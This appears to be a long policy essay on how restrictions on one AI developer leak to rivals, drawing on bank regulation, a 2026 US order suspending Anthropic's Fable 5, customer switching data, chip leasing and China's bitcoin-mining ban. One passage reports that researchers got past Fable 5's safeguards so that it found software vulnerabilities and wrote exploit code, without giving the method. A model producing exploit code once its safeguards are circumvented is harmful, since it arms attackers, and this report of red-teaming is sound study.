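An AI regulator faces a similar choice between an order to one named company and a rule on the product. A national ban on selling any model that fails a given test would also cover the company's rivals, provided that the test works and the regulator can apply it to foreign firms.

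### Lending that moved to nonbanks

In 2013 the three main US bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged lending, meaning loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2016) write in *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* that the regulators were worried because the market was growing fast, unregulated investors were rushing in and lending standards were slipping, much as they had in mortgages before the financial crisis.

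The guidance reduced this lending at banks, mainly at the large ones that supervisors watch most closely, but only after the regulators issued clarifications in 2014. Some of the business went to nonbank lenders, which the guidance did not cover. *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) reports that the nonbanks' lending policies were no laxer than the banks' had been.

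But the nonbanks also borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans. If so, some of the risk returned to the banking system indirectly. A bank that had stopped lending to an indebted company might now be lending to the nonbank that had replaced it. The nonbank's own investors would absorb the first losses, so the bank was probably safer than if it had made the loan itself, but it was still exposed. An earlier version of *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* concludes that the guidance cut banks' leveraged lending, but that whether it achieved its broader aim is less clear.

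Something similar could happen in AI. A developer under a growth cap might rent its idle chips to the rival taking its customers, and an investor with stakes in both would lose little from the restriction. A regulator who looked only at the restricted company's own sales would miss this.

The same movement happened on a larger scale in American mortgage lending, where nonbanks nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015. Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru found that banks pulled back most in the places where new rules weighed on them most heavily, and that nonbanks partly filled the gap. Using a model, they attribute roughly 60% of the nonbanks' growth to regulation and about 30% to better technology, such as online applications. The 60% isn't a leakage rate either, because it is a share of the nonbanks' growth rather than of the banks' decline.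 By their estimate, an analyst who attributed all of the nonbanks' growth to regulation would be wrong about roughly 40% of it.

Rustom Irani and colleagues found a similar pattern in large corporate loans shared by several lenders. When new capital rules constrained weaker banks, those banks kept smaller shares of these loans and nonbanks bought the rest, especially when the loans required the most capital. In the 2008 crisis, loans held by nonbanks with unstable funding were less likely to be renewed, and their prices swung more. Customers who switch to a less stable supplier may therefore lose it when they most need it.

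### India's weak banks and the cap on Wells Fargo

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, revised its prompt corrective action rule in 2017. Within about a year, it had 11 of India's 21 state-owned banks under limits on things like dividends and new branches. It told one of them, Dena Bank, to stop making new loans.

Borrowers could turn to private banks or nonbank lenders, and both gained market share in those years. Leakage could explain this, but the state-owned banks were already struggling with bad loans and would have lost some customers even without the restrictions. Separating the two explanations would require comparing restricted banks with equally weak ones that narrowly avoided the rule. In September 2018 IL&FS, a large infrastructure financier, defaulted, and many nonbank lenders suddenly struggled to borrow. Customers who had moved to them found that credit was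 shrinking there too.

The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo is the closest match to an order against a single large company. In February 2018, after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Fed barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The cap lasted until June 2025. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, but it had to offset any growth in one part of the business by shrinking another.

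Wells Fargo's rivals had no such limit. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion in assets, and Bank of America from about $2.3 trillion to $3.3 trillion. Wells Fargo ended the period at roughly the same size. Not all of the rivals' growth was leakage. Households and companies deposited a lot of money in big banks during the pandemic, and JPMorgan bought a failed competitor, First Republic, in 2023. Estimating the leakage would require a good guess at how fast Wells Fargo would have grown without the cap, and with its damaged reputation it might not have kept pace with the others.

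The cap also differed from the bans that AI proposals often describe because existing customers could stay. The business that moved was mostly future growth, including people who never opened an account at Wells Fargo because it was not trying to attract them. A study that followed departing customers would miss these people because they never switched banks. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed the cap for pandemic relief loans to small businesses, presumably because it doubted that other banks, though numerous, could reach all of Wells Fargo's customers in time.

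### What carries over to AI developers

The British result on who benefits carries over best to AI. When an order names one AI developer, its rivals are in much the same position as the foreign branches were, because they serve the same customers and the order does not bind them. If the order also leaves out the developer's affiliates, work may move to them faster and further than it would to a competitor, as it did with sister branches.

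The one-third figure applies much less well to AI. It is an average over 173 branches, most of them small, so it depends little on what any one branch does. With only a few frontier developers, the outcome could depend on a single rival. If the closest rival has no spare chips when the order arrives, very little activity may move for weeks, and if it has plenty, almost all of it might. The British changes were also mostly small, often less than one percentage point, and they made lending more expensive without forbidding it. The data don't show what would have happened if the FSA had told a large bank to stop lending.

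A bank branch that wants to lend another £10 million needs funding and a loan officer. An AI company that already has a good model and enough chips can take on new customers almost as easily, but a company without such a model has to train one first, which only a few can afford. So I expect a ban on sales to leak quickly and a ban on training to leak slowly, mostly to the few developers that could have done the same training anyway.

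An AI developer's customers can probably switch to a rival more easily than a bank's borrowers can. A business loan depends on what the lender has learned about the borrower, which is one reason bonds did not replace loans in Britain. Many software companies can send their requests to a different AI model with modest changes. A public order against an AI developer also makes switching easier, because competitors can read it the day it appears and approach the developer's customers. British capital requirements were secret, so an outside lender learned of a restriction only when a borrower came looking for money.

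The most fundamental difference between the two cases is that frontier capability, unlike lending, doesn't add up across firms. If a third of a lending restriction's effect is lost to leakage, total lending still falls by two-thirds of the intended amount. But a rival that gains only a few of a restricted AI developer's customers may still reach a dangerous capability as soon as that developer would have.

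A restriction can achieve some purposes even if leakage is complete. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts point out that if a capital rule is meant to strengthen a country's own banks, it matters little whether borrowers switch to foreign ones. Similarly, an order that makes a developer protect its model from theft before selling it again leaves the model better protected, wherever its customers went in the meantime.

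## Customers moving to other developers

When an order takes an AI model off the market, some customers can move their work to a rival within minutes, while others need most of a year. Many instead use an older model from the same developer. Two American cases from 2026 cover this range. In February the Pentagon decided to stop using Anthropic's products, and in June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models.

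### How a switch works

Business software usually reaches an AI model through an application programming interface (API), a set format for sending text to the developer's servers and receiving text back. These formats are similar, and some developers match a competitor's. *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, a note from the market-research company Sacra, reports that the API of the Chinese developer DeepSeek works with software built for OpenAI's. To switch developers in the simplest case, a programmer only has to change the model's name and the address to which the program sends its requests.

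Routing services such as OpenRouter make this easier still, because they offer hundreds of models through one account and one format. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. According to Vercel's monthly traffic report *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), changing models there takes one line of code. A customer can also choose a fallback model in advance, which takes over when the first one stops responding. An order that cut off the first model could therefore move a company's traffic before anyone at the company had heard of it.

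Large customers already tend to use many models at once. Heavy workloads on AI Gateway use more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between the two months, and three in five changed at least a quarter. The investor Tunguz (2025) found that most models on OpenRouter lose 60–70% of their users within a month.

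These customers chose a routing service because they wanted to be able to switch, so the figures overstate how readily customers switch across the whole market. Many companies buy directly from a developer or through a large cloud provider.

### What slows a switch

In a legal guide to the June order, National Law Review (2026) advises companies to check several constraints before they move work to another model: any internal policies on suppliers, promises to customers, limits on where data can go, and industry rules that require new testing. A bank that spent months validating one model for reading loan documents can't assume that another will make the same mistakes at the same rate.

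Data rules can prevent a customer from using a model. Retool, which sells a platform for building software, promises in nearly all its contracts to delete customers' data by default. Anthropic announced that it would keep Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, so Retool never used the model, according to *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The same promise would keep Retool from moving to any rival with a similar retention rule.

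Contracts have become less of an obstacle to switching, at least for Anthropic's customers. Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026) explains that the company's older business contracts included a generous allowance of tokens at a flat rate, so a customer that moved its work elsewhere still paid for that allowance. New contracts charge $20 per employee a month for access and bill usage separately, so a customer that sends half its work to a rival saves about half its usage charges. Tunguz expects big companies to concentrate their spending on one or two AI suppliers, as they did with cloud computing, which would slow switching again.

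A company that switches models also has to change the instructions and tests it wrote for the old one. *Quantitative Analysis*, a personal study of the June order, notes that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, needs about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 needs 16,000. A replacement that looks cheap per token may therefore save less per task than its price suggests. At Uber, the share of engineers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from 32% in December 2025 to 84% in March 2026. Moving 5,000 people to another tool means changing their habits as well as the code.

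### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

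On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export-control powers and applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. National Law Review calls it the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

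The order did not forbid sales to Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept all its others running. This complicates estimates of leakage, because only foreign users who moved from Fable 5 to a rival's model were getting around the order's purpose, and usage data don't separate them from Americans who made the same move.

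Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back to Anthropic's platforms on July 1, after about two and a half weeks offline. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter account of the dispute, adds that customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services got it back soon afterwards.

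Fable 5 was stricter when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Requests it blocks go to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable Anthropic model.

Anthropic also tested whether other models could do what had alarmed the government. It reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its cheapest, reproduced the exploit code. If that is right, anyone who wanted this help could get it from models the order did not cover, so switching models left the risk per user about the same. Anthropic had an interest in that result. It also says the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, so outsiders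 can examine only the company's side of the argument.

### Where the work went in June

Customers had little Fable 5 work to move elsewhere. In its first four days on AI Gateway, the model received 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). The only week-by-week data come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), which calculated each developer's share of tokens from OpenRouter's public figures.

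| Week in June 2026 | All traffic (tokens) | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM models) | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| 9–15 | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% | 7.3% |

The study concludes that Z.ai's GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost, but the traffic figures don't support that. Anthropic's traffic fell by 0.32 trillion tokens, from 5.95 trillion in the second week to 5.63 trillion in the fourth. Z.ai's traffic rose by nearly 2 trillion, about six times as much, so most of its gain must have come from somewhere else.

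The daily figures also suggest that the launch of GLM-5.2 did more than the order to increase GLM's traffic. From June 13 to 15, just after the order, GLM's traffic stayed between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, below its usual 63 billion. It jumped to 262 billion on June 16, the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. The order may still have made developers more willing to try the new model.

OpenAI is a better candidate. Its share rose from 2.9% to 4.5% in the two weeks after the order, and its GPT-5.5 was the obvious substitute for Fable 5, at half the price per token according to The Next Web. But 2.9% was a dip from the week before, so some of the rise may be a recovery. The government had also separately required a restricted preview of OpenAI's next family of models, GPT-5.6, before their wider release in July. Without that requirement, OpenAI might have launched GPT-5.6 widely in June and drawn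 more customers from Anthropic.

Even the size of Anthropic's loss depends on what it is compared with. Its weekly tokens fell by 0.32 trillion. It lost about 0.5 trillion in the last week if it would otherwise have kept its 19.1% share from before the launch, or about 1 trillion if it would have kept 20.7%. The totals are also doubtful. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* gives OpenRouter's traffic for the week ending June 15 as 47.1 trillion tokens, up 6% on the week before, whereas the study gives 29 trillion and growth of about 21%. The study counted only the tokens that customers sent in, which may explain part of the gap.

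Spending data are coarser. On AI Gateway, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, the same as in April, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. The June figures combine the eight days before Fable 5's release, its few days on sale and the weeks without it. Slash's *Where Businesses Put Their AI Budgets in June 2026* (2026), which used company card payments from the 30 days to June 24, also found that OpenAI had gained a significant share, but more than half of that period came before the order.

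Only the Financial Times ties a loss directly to the order. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's decision, and then rebounded. Annualized revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. The slowdown suggests that Anthropic lost some sales because of the order, but it doesn't show whether customers spent the money with a rival or didn't spend it at all. No published data isolate the order's effect on where customers went.

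When Fable 5 returned, its daily volume on AI Gateway went back almost exactly to its level before the order. Nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before. But the July count covers a whole month and the June count only a few days, so most July users would have been newcomers even if every original team had come back. Vercel's conclusion that the work came back with different customers is therefore too strong.

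### Falling back on an older Claude model

For most Fable 5 customers, the easiest replacement was Opus 4.8. It came from the same supplier under the same contract, so customers had no new company to approve. Subscribers had been getting Fable 5 at no extra cost under a launch offer due to end on June 22, and they could return to the older model without paying more.

Spending data suggest that most of Anthropic's business came from its older models. Ramp, a payments company that tracks the AI spending of its 70,000 business customers, found that more than two months after its release, Fable 5 had leveled off at about 11% of their spending on Anthropic's tools. Willison (2026) quotes Ramp's breakdown for July, in which Opus 4.8 alone accounted for 28.0%. These figures and the modest fall in Anthropic's share on AI Gateway make it likely that many customers stayed, although Vercel's June figures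 don't show how much Opus 4.8 gained after June 12.

This kind of substitution within one company lowers the diversion ratio to its rivals, but whether it serves the regulator depends on the order's aim. If the aim was to keep foreign users away from the most capable model, customers' return to Opus 4.8 served it. If the aim was to stop the technique that the Amazon researchers found, the switch achieved nothing, because Opus 4.8 could do the same work, according to Anthropic's own tests.

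It also means the same order would hurt some developers far more than others. A company with several good models can lose its newest one and keep most of its customers, while a company with only one model would lose them all, presumably to competitors. A ban on a developer's whole range would therefore probably cause more leakage than the June case did.

### European companies and the order

The order was aimed at foreign users, and European companies had the clearest reason to look for other suppliers. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or region controls itself, was at the center of the discussion at the VivaTech conference in Paris the following week.

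Some large firms already had alternatives. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens uses the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European ones. Renault has worked with Google, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and DeepSeek. Unlike a subscription, a downloaded open-weight model keeps working after an order restricting its developer.

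The same article quotes several specialists who think most European firms will stay with American suppliers. Francesca Musiani of France's National Centre for Scientific Research says most value productivity and competitiveness more than full control over their AI. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe broadly agrees, but sees more concern in industries of geopolitical importance. Tim Pfaelzer of the data company Veeam worries that firms anxious about dependence might adopt no new technology at all. A restriction would then reduce total AI use instead of moving it to other developers.

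These accounts are compatible, since a company can add a second supplier without buying less from the first. Siemens and Renault said in the weeks around the order that they used several suppliers, but the article doesn't say that they began because of it. A company that already uses several suppliers could switch faster next time. David Zhu, who runs the sales-software startup Reevo, gave cost and a wish to rely less on any one developer as his reasons for moving work from Anthropic to OpenAI. If the June order led more customers to keep a second supplier ready, it may have increased the leakage from future orders even if it caused little itself.

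### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company had set the limits and the government objected to them. Anthropic had held a contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded a version without those limits, and Amodei refused.

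On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually given to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Later that day, OpenAI announced an agreement for the same kind of classified work, according to Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026).

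IT-Online's *Pentagon signs OpenAI as Anthropic deadline passes* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and had more guardrails than Anthropic's. Reason was skeptical and described the deal as allowing all lawful uses. If OpenAI's terms were as strict as it claimed, the Pentagon gained little from the change except a more agreeable supplier. If they were looser, the uses that Anthropic refused may have moved to a company that allows them, which from Anthropic's point of view is leakage from its restriction.

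The Pentagon took most of a year to move its work off Claude, though it signed a new supplier in a day. AP's *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Trump gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude from the military systems it was built into, and that rivals could use the time to get the clearances needed for classified work. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The six months ended in August, but in mid-September Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still only about to finish moving its classified work.

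The label affected other customers unevenly. Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, while the company argued that the label covered only defense work. Lockheed Martin was among the contractors that began to distance themselves from Anthropic (Gamereactor, *Pentagon officially labels Anthropic a supply chain risk "effective immediately"*). A federal court then provisionally suspended the designation as unlawful (Netzwoche, *US-Gericht stoppt Einstufung von Anthropic als Sicherheitsrisiko*, 2026), but in September Anthropic lost its fight to remove it (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

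Civilian customers showed no sign of leaving. Three weeks after the ban, Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reported Ramp data showing that Anthropic received more than 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time. In early January, Anthropic and OpenAI had split that spending evenly. In April, 34.4% of Ramp's customers paid for Anthropic's products and 32.3% paid for OpenAI's, the first time Anthropic had led.

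The dispute may have won Anthropic some sympathy, but business subscriptions to Claude Code had already quadrupled between the start of the year and February. In the Pentagon case, the restriction moved one kind of work to a rival while Anthropic grew quickly in every other market, so the move would not have been visible in its total sales.

### Spending shares over 2026

Anthropic had lost its lead over OpenAI by the autumn. OpenRouter found that among some 120,000 companies using both firms' tools, Anthropic's share of their combined spending fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September. Spending by Ramp's customers converged similarly. In mid-September they spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since December, though Anthropic was narrowly ahead again by the end of the week. Both samples lean toward technology companies, and Ramp's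 leaves out individual developers.

Price and performance explain this change better than the June order does. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the summer and soon cut the price of one version, Luna, by 80% and of another, Terra, by 20%. Retool's chief executive, David Hsu, said the new models were the main reason his company now mostly uses OpenAI, and put the saving at about 20%. Hammond reports that by August analysts and investors ranked political uncertainty behind price and performance as a reason for choosing a model.

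Price cuts also distort spending shares. A customer who uses three times as many Luna tokens after an 80% cut pays only 60% of the old bill, so OpenAI's share of spending can fall while its share of the work rises. Price differences between developers have the same effect. In July, DeepSeek processed a quarter of AI Gateway's tokens but received a tiny part of the spending, while Anthropic received 65.1% of the spending for 29.8% of the tokens.

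Comparing only two companies also leaves out spending that moves to other developers. Suppose customers spend $75 with Anthropic and $25 with OpenAI, and then move $50 of the Anthropic money to Google and Chinese developers. The split between Anthropic and OpenAI becomes even, so OpenAI appears to have caught up, although it still receives only $25.

Chinese developers were growing fast over this period, but their rise began before the order. Chinese models passed American ones on OpenRouter around March 19, nearly three months before the Fable 5 order, according to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026). Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) shows that DeepSeek's share of tokens on AI Gateway rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May.

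Vercel's July data also suggest that much of this growth did not draw spending away from Anthropic. Open-weight models more than doubled their share of spending that month, to 8.6%, but Google accounted for most of the share that the four largest American developers lost. Vercel argues that DeepSeek and Opus were never competing for the same work. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, released in June and July, were the first open-weight models on its service to take a meaningful share of the work that closed models used to do.

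Google reversed its decline in November. On one Sunday that month, OpenRouter's users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026). A month earlier, Google's share of the two companies' combined total was about a quarter. Google had launched Gemini 4 Neon on November 18 at prices 25% below Claude Opus 5.5's.

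The claim that Google overtook Anthropic rests on a single day's spending, as Gigazine's *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に* (2026) notes. That day was a Sunday, which probably includes less office work than a weekday, and customers often try a new model heavily in its first days. One user in Gigazine's report plans his programming with Neon and finishes it with Opus 5.5, so even an enthusiastic early customer kept paying both companies. Anthropic still had a wide lead among large businesses. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, put the company's share of business spending on model APIs at 55% and Google's at 9%.

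## Computing power, staff and know-how moving to rivals

A rival needs more chips, and usually more people, to serve the customers a restricted developer loses or to build the model that developer may no longer train. The restricted developer may have both to spare. Contracts largely determine whether its chips reach the rival, while the main constraint on its staff moving is employment law, which in California favors employees who want to leave.

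### What a restricted developer can do with spare chips

If a regulator barred a developer from starting new training runs but let it keep selling its existing models, the developer would probably use most of the spare chips to serve customers. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed his AI developer xAI. The deal covered more than 220,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work), according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Anthropic said the capacity was for its subscribers. It also doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code and raised the limits on API requests for its Opus models. Customers had evidently wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so under a training ban it could use its training chips to serve them.

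The chips could also run experiments, since a ban on training runs above a certain size leaves smaller ones lawful. Researchers use small runs to find the methods for the next large one. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources toward safety in the meantime.

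Switching the chips off saves very little money. Nvidia's B300 chip rented for $7.19 an hour in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. If the chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it costs 16 cents an hour. An owner who cannot use the chip would do better renting it out, even at a tenth of the market price, than switching it off.

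### Who owns the chips and what the contract allows

SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Musk's company had built Colossus 1 to train Grok, a rival to Anthropic's Claude, but Grok had far fewer users than the leading products, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. IT之家's *Anthropic 与 SpaceX 签署最高 845 亿美元算力协议* reports that SpaceX told investors the deal let it earn money from unused computing capacity. No regulator had restricted SpaceX, but a developer under a training ban would have the same reason to rent out its computing capacity.

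The deal also came together quickly. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, dates Anthropic's visit to Musk to late March, and the companies announced the lease in early May. Anthropic also asked Meta for chips, but Meta decided against it for the time being. A company can always refuse to lease computing power to a competitor, though SpaceX had less reason to. IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* quotes SpaceX as saying it had enough capacity left for its own models. SpaceX also expected to sign more deals of this kind.

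Suppose a regulator restricts Anthropic, which rents computing power from SpaceX. According to the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, it could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are available (Infobae, *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo*, 2026). Neither side can cancel before early 2027, but after that either can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic mostly can't cancel its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and has to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

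The SpaceX contract requires three months' notice, so a six-week training ban would free no chips. If the ban had no end date, Anthropic could give notice, and SpaceX would get the chips back after the notice period and could use them to train Grok. Musk said in November that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, although he expected the opposite.

A contract that cannot be cancelled keeps the chips with the restricted developer unless both sides agree otherwise. They might well agree if rental prices have risen. Suppose a developer pays $4 an hour for a chip that now rents for $7. The cloud provider could release the developer from the contract and earn $3 an hour more by renting the chip to a rival, while the developer would stop paying for a chip it can't use. If the market price had fallen to $3, the provider would lose $1 an hour by releasing the developer, so it would probably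 hold the developer to the contract.

| How the developer holds the chips | Cost of not using them | How a rival could get them |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the data center | Money already spent, minus a small saving on electricity | The developer rents them out, as SpaceX did |
| Contract it cannot cancel | The full fee until the contract ends | The developer sublets, if the contract allows, or the provider agrees to release it |
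| Contract with 90 days' notice | The fee for three more months | The provider takes them back, then uses them or rents them out again |
| Pays by the hour | Nothing | The provider rents them to the next customer, possibly the same day |

In the last two rows, the cloud provider decides who gets the chips. An order addressed only to the developer doesn't bind that provider, which may have AI models of its own. Google, for instance, supplies Anthropic with computing power and also competes with it.

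### Why freed chips are likely to find a user

When customers are already waiting for computing power, a rival is likely to take any that becomes available. Hindustan Times reported that the price of renting Nvidia's older H100 chip on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year. Cloud companies had begun asking for multi-year commitments, with up to 30% paid up front. New data centers take years to build, and some announced projects are cancelled or scaled back, so chips that already have a building and a power supply are especially valuable. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that by November, startups that rent cloud capacity and resell it were finding it harder to get enough, and some had started to buy chips.

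The shortage may not last. McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, describes AI companies reselling spare capacity and a broker who expected developers to rent out their chips between training runs. Prices for multi-year rentals had fallen considerably. Published price indexes were holding roughly steady, but they mostly cover small specialist clouds, which have a much smaller share of the market than Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In a glut, a restricted developer's chips might still move to a rival, but the restriction would add little to what the rival could do, because it could have rented similar chips anyway.

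A limited example of how computing power is resold comes from November 2026, when the US government tightened the rules that had let Chinese technology companies rent advanced Nvidia chips in other Asian countries. Data centers that had counted on those customers started looking for American ones, according to Ronit Jain, whose startup Liquid Compute tracks prices at more than 200 providers. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19. Jain is building an exchange for computing capacity, so he has an interest in talking about resale, and he did not name any buyers. He also said that prices were already falling in October, before the announcement, so the rule may account for only part of the drop.

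### Why scattered chips do not make a frontier training run

A rival that picks up a few hundred chips from each of many data centers can serve more customers, but it would struggle to train a frontier model on them. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million days on one chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need roughly 32,000 such chips. One startup in Hindustan Times' report needed 120 GPUs for two months, about 1/400 as much chip time, and could not find a suitable contract.

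The chips also have to work together. Usually, each chip processes part of the training data, then all of them combine their calculated changes to the model before starting the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, a full set of changes is two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. A step may need only a few seconds of computing, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

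Developers can get around part of this problem. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers linked by its own fast network. Researchers have also trained smaller models over ordinary internet connections by letting each site work alone for many steps before sharing its changes. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because a lot of the computing goes into generating practice answers, which doesn't require constant communication.

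Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators could find it harder to monitor AI developers if progress comes increasingly from methods other than pretraining. Pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, requires so much scarce hardware that regulators can keep track of the few companies able to do it. With other methods, more companies could reach the frontier, and scattered chips would be more useful to a rival than they are for pretraining.

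A rival that owns a large cluster can more simply move its customers to the scattered chips and use the cluster for training. That would raise the speed factor in the pause calculation even if none of the restricted developer's chips took part in the rival's training run. A regulator who checked only whether those chips were training another company's model would miss this.

### How computing moved after China banned bitcoin mining

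In June 2021 China shut down bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to guess a number and the winner receives new bitcoins. The number of guesses per second, called the hashrate, measures the whole network's computing power. Researchers could therefore track the ban's effect almost daily, and few other restrictions on computing have produced such good data.

The network's hashrate fell by 38% that month, according to the University of Cambridge report *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). Between the end of April and the end of August, the US share of the total rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%. These shares rose partly because the total shrank. If 38% of the network had vanished and nobody elsewhere had added a machine, the US share would still have risen to about 27%.

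A later update, Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), gives the amount of computing power in each country. American capacity grew by about 2 exahashes (billion billion guesses) a second each month in the first half of 2021, and by about 8 a month in July and August. China's ban probably caused most of that acceleration, since it pushed Chinese miners to look for somewhere else to run their machines.

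The whole network hit its low of 57 exahashes a second on June 27 and had almost returned to its pre-ban level by December 21. In February 2022 it reached a record 248. The leakage rate was probably lower than the nearly 100% implied by these figures, because the network would have kept growing without the ban.

Some of the machines had also probably never left China, so that part of the recovery was evasion rather than leakage. China's reported share of the network fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. They thought it more likely that many had kept mining throughout and used foreign internet addresses to hide their location. In January 2022 China still had 21% of the network, or about 40 of its 188 exahashes a second.

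A new host country may not keep the business it gains. Kazakhstan took in many of the departing miners, and its capacity peaked in October 2021. Then the country suffered power cuts, raised taxes on miners and shut off the internet for a week during protests. By January 2022 its share had fallen to 13%.

AI computing would be slower to move physically than bitcoin mining. Mining machines work independently and need little more than electricity and an ordinary internet connection, so an owner can spread them over many small sites. A cluster for training frontier models needs fast internal connections, heavy cooling and hundreds of megawatts of power in one building. Musk's team took pride in building Colossus 1 in 122 days, which suggests that most such projects take longer.

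Bitcoin pays a fixed total reward, so when the Chinese machines shut down, every remaining miner earned more, which drew in new capacity. When a rival stops training, an AI company, by contrast, gains only if it can win customers or hire people.

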